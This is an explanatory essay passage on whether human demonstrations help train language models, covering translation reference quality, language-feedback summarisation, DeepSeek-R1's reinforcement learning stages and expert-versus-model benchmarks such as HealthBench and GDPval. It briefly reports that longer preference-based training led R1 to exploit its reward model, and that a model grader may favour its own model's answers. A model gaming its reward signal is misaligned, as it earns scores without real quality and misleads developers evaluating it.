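Machine translation relied on human examples before chatbots existed. Researchers call the human translation of a sentence the gold reference. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) asked whether these references are "gold or gilded". They took 2,009 sentences from FLORES-200 for each of ten translation directions, to and from English for German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. They used two automatic metrics to score the human translations and those by GPT-4 and ALMA, a smaller model built for translation. Both metrics are large neural networks that take the source sentence and the translation as input, but no reference.

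The table gives average scores, and in brackets the share of sentences on which the metric rated the model above the human text.

| Direction and metric | Human text | ALMA | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English, KIWI-XXL | 85.3 | 88.3 (73%) | 89.2 (79%) |
| Into English, XCOMET | 88.8 | 92.7 (60%) | 94.7 (54%) |
| Out of English, KIWI-XXL | 87.9 | 85.6 (42%) | 87.3 (49%) |
| Out of English, XCOMET | 94.4 | 93.1 (35%) | 94.2 (38%) |

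The models look clearly better when translating into English and slightly worse when translating out of it. But the sentences in FLORES-200 were originally written in English, and translators produced the versions in other languages. A model translating into English is therefore translating a translation back, and its "reference" is the original sentence. The metrics score it higher for staying close to the foreign version, including any mistakes the translator made.

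The paper's own example of a flawed reference seems to be such a case. The English text is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", where CEP stands for Haiti's electoral council. The Chinese version says that Martelly was selected for the council for the fifth time. Both models translated the Chinese faithfully, and Xu and colleagues fault the English for leaving information out. But Michel Martelly was Haiti's president, so the English probably means that this was the fifth council of his presidency. If so, the human error is in the Chinese version.

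When Xu and colleagues scored translations of texts from translation competitions, GPT-4 scored higher than the human-written references both into and out of English, though out of English only by 83.8 to 83.5 on one metric and 93.2 to 92.9 on the other. The metrics generally agree well with human ratings, so these results are a good reason to suspect that many references are mediocre. They don't establish that people would prefer the models' translations, because the study's only human evaluation didn't include the references. In that evaluation, four bilingual speakers rated translations of 400 Chinese sentences, produced by ALMA and an improved version of it.

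The improved version is the more useful result here. For each sentence, the metrics picked the best and worst of the three candidates, one of which was the human text. Simply fine-tuning ALMA on the best candidates did little. Out of English, its KIWI-XXL score on the competition texts went from 82.7 to 82.4, and into English from 81.5 to 82.0. So the team used a loss that also includes the worst candidate:

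loss = −log σ(β log π(best) − β log π(worst)) − log π(best).

The last term is the ordinary copying loss. In the first term, σ turns the difference between the two log-probabilities into a number between 0 and 1, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss therefore falls as the policy makes the best translation more likely relative to the worst. Training with this loss raised the scores to 85.7 and 82.4. The bilingual speakers also rated the resulting model higher, at 5.16 out of 6 on average, compared with 4.86 for the original ALMA.

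The worst candidates were mostly decent translations with a small flaw. When the researchers replaced them with texts damaged by deleting and swapping words, the score for translating out of English fell from 85.7 to 83.1. A careful but imperfect human translation can be valuable in this kind of training as an example of what to avoid.

### When worse examples train a better model

If demonstrator error were the whole problem, better demonstrations should give better models. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, found a case in which they didn't. Their method works as follows:

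1. A language model summarises a Reddit post.
2. A person writes down the summary's most important shortcoming.
3. A language model writes five revised versions in response.
4. A language model picks the version that best deals with the criticism.
5. The developer fine-tunes a model on the chosen versions.

The people who wrote the criticisms also wrote an ideal summary of each post, which evaluators preferred to the original poster's summary 72% of the time. These ideal summaries were also generally better than the revised versions, and covered the most important point of the criticism 74% of the time, compared with 57% for the revisions.

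The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on 5,000 revisions and, separately, on 5,000 human summaries, then had evaluators compare each model's output with human-written summaries. The model trained on revisions won 31.3% of the time, and the model trained on human summaries won 28.9%. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the gap could easily be chance. But the model trained on revisions also did better when each model had only 100 or 1,000 examples. The team had chosen the training settings to suit the human summaries, which should, if anything, have favoured the model trained on them. People had rated the human summaries higher than the revisions, but training on them didn't produce a better model.

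Scheurer and colleagues offer two explanations. The revisions were easier for GPT-3 to predict than the human summaries, both before and after fine-tuning, presumably because a similar model had written them. Training on the revisions also changed GPT-3 more, which surprised the team, since a model should need less change to learn text close to its own style. Both results might be due to consistency, since a single model wrote all the revisions and each example therefore changes GPT-3 in roughly the same direction, while the human summaries come from many writers whose differing habits partly cancel out.

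Neither kind of example was enough to produce summaries as good as human-written ones. The model trained on revisions matched them only when a reward model trained on comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries it wrote. Evaluators preferred the chosen summary to a human-written one 50.8% of the time.

In OpenAI's 2020 study, the larger model's summaries beat the Reddit posters' about 65% of the time, while those by Scheurer and colleagues' writers beat the posters' 72% of the time. Combining the odds as before suggests that the model would have beaten these writers only about 42% of the time. That estimate isn't precise, because the two studies used different judges and instructions, but whether a model outperforms human demonstrations clearly depends on who wrote them.

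### Other reasons copying falls short

Stiennon and colleagues list low-quality demonstrations as one of three reasons why copying misses what readers want. Another is the drift described earlier. The third is that the loss doesn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. Suppose a good summary says that a firm "bought" a rival in 2016. A policy that gives "bought" and "acquired" a probability of 0.5 each has a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69, on that word. It would have the same loss on the year if it gave 2016 and a wrong year 0.5 each, even though a reader would hardly notice "acquired" but would be misled by the wrong year.

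The translation results add a missing ingredient, since examples of good work alone don't show a model which of its near misses to avoid.

Human-written answers can also do harm when they contain information the model lacks. If a specialist's answer includes a figure that was absent from the pretraining data, training on that answer teaches the model to produce a precise figure in similar places, whether or not it learned one in pretraining. The model may therefore learn to invent things even though the specialist made no mistake. A similar effect could explain part of the advantage of model-written examples, which contain only what a model could generate.

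Human-written answers also leave things out. An expert writing the solution to a mathematics problem usually omits the dead ends, second thoughts and checks, so the reader gets a clean argument without seeing how anyone found it. The Chinese company DeepSeek based a model on this point.

### Letting the answer decide

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Daya Guo, Dejian Yang and colleagues write that human answers "often omit critical reasoning components", such as reflection and verification. They suspected that fine-tuning on such answers would keep a model from finding better ways to reason, so they applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning first. They rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places, but did not show it how to reason or judge the reasoning itself.

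For each question, the model, called R1-Zero, writes 16 answers. Each answer's advantage is

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation,

with both statistics taken over the 16. Leaving aside the format, suppose 4 answers are right and earn 1 while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes whatever reasoning led to the right answers more likely. When all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question.

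R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human contestant's. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives without being shown examples of either.

The process still depended on human work. The model's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and code from web pages and books, so it contained many worked solutions. It also contained some answers by OpenAI's models that were on the web. The checks relied on reference answers and test cases, and a wrong reference answer would have rewarded wrong answers from the model. The team left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to determine whether they were correct.

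R1-Zero's output was also unpleasant to read and mixed English with Chinese. To fix this in the final model, R1, the team had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's correct solutions in a natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The team fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on several thousand such examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and further fine-tuning.

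| Stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, answer checks alone | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| Fine-tuned on rewritten solutions | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| Then trained on answer checks | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| Then fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Then trained on answer checks and preferences (R1) | 79.8% | 83.3% |

Imitation worked well in the second row, where a few thousand examples raised a model's score from 15.6% to 59.0%. But the examples were correct solutions that another model had written in a human style, so the trained model was imitating very strictly selected answers. Training on these examples also improved instruction following far more than the answer checks had.

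Of the 800,000 examples in the later round, about 600,000 were the model's own solutions, filtered for correctness. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and included parts of the fine-tuning data for an earlier DeepSeek model. The team says that where it had no reliable signal, it used human annotation to create supervised data and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. Rewards based on preferences were used only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led the model to exploit the reward model, the over-optimisation described earlier. The preferences used to train the reward model for helpfulness came from the earlier DeepSeek model, which compared pairs of answers, rather than directly from people.

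Human examples therefore remained most important where judgments of answers were least reliable. Demonstrators make mistakes in these areas too but, for the reasons given earlier, copying their answers is less risky than training for long against a poor judge.

### What experts write now

Developers say little about how many expert-written answers they use to train their newest models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, credits pretraining, reinforcement learning, alignment research and targeted training for professional work, but doesn't give the share of human examples. More is known about the benchmarks companies use to test models. For these, experts write answers for models to compete with, write grading checklists, and judge which of two pieces of work is better.

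HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark for medical questions, relies mainly on checklists. TechRound's *What is OpenAI HealthBench* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, each worth up to 10 points or a penalty. GPT-4.1 checks answers against these criteria, and OpenAI found that the model agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

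According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, answers that doctors wrote unaided scored lowest, though doctors could improve the answers of September 2024 models by editing them. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors.

Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) gave doctors better conditions in a successor, HealthBench Professional. Specialists in the relevant field answered every task with web access and no time limit. The best system, a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians, still outscored them. According to Corti's *Symphony outperforms OpenAI on HealthBench*, the benchmark has 525 tasks, and at least three doctors wrote and settled the criteria for each. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 63.4% and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9%.

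A checklist score captures only part of what makes a medical answer good. Suppose the checklist for a question about chest pain gives 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted. A doctor who writes only "call an ambulance now" gets 67%, and a model that does both gets 100%, although the patient may be just as safe with the doctor's reply. HealthBench Professional deducts points for long answers, which removes some of the advantage of saying more. But its grader is a version of GPT-5.4, so that model may have outscored the doctors partly because models favor their own answers.

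For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, who supplied 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task came with a finished product, such as a legal memo or a spreadsheet. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the human product with a model's, spending more than an hour on each comparison. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, reports 70.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

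Two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons, so a single verdict is weak evidence, though an average over hundreds of verdicts is more reliable. The graders may also have recognised some of the models, since Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

### Where experts still do better

When experts in GDPval preferred the human's work, it was usually because the model hadn't fully followed the instructions. GPT-5 was the exception and lost mainly on formatting. Prompting it to check its work and look at the finished pages raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. These failures suggest carelessness more than a lack of expertise, and correcting them doesn't require thousands of expert-written memos.

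The models did surprisingly poorly on tasks that called for plain text. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports win rates of 14% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 22% for GPT-5 on these tasks, while Claude won 45% to 48% with spreadsheets, PDFs and slides. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the text tasks came from different kinds of work, so the lower rates don't necessarily show that experts still wrote better prose. The figures are also a poor guide to current models, because they are more than a year old and OpenAI's main results for GPT-6 Astra don't include GDPval.

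GDPval leaves out much of what experts know. Each task comes with its full context, and the model gets one attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on a lot of unwritten knowledge, and found that models did worse when they had less context. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* also says that self-contained tasks limit how realistic GDPval is. It contrasts GDPval with RLI, a benchmark of multimedia projects that take people several days, on which the best scores were then below 5%.

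Leading models also fell short in Epoch AI's November 2026 tests on its own research tasks, described earlier. On work like this, an expert's answer still contains something the models can't reliably produce. These answers are harder to collect than Reddit summaries were, because their quality depends largely on knowledge of the organisation and its earlier decisions, which the expert may never have written down.
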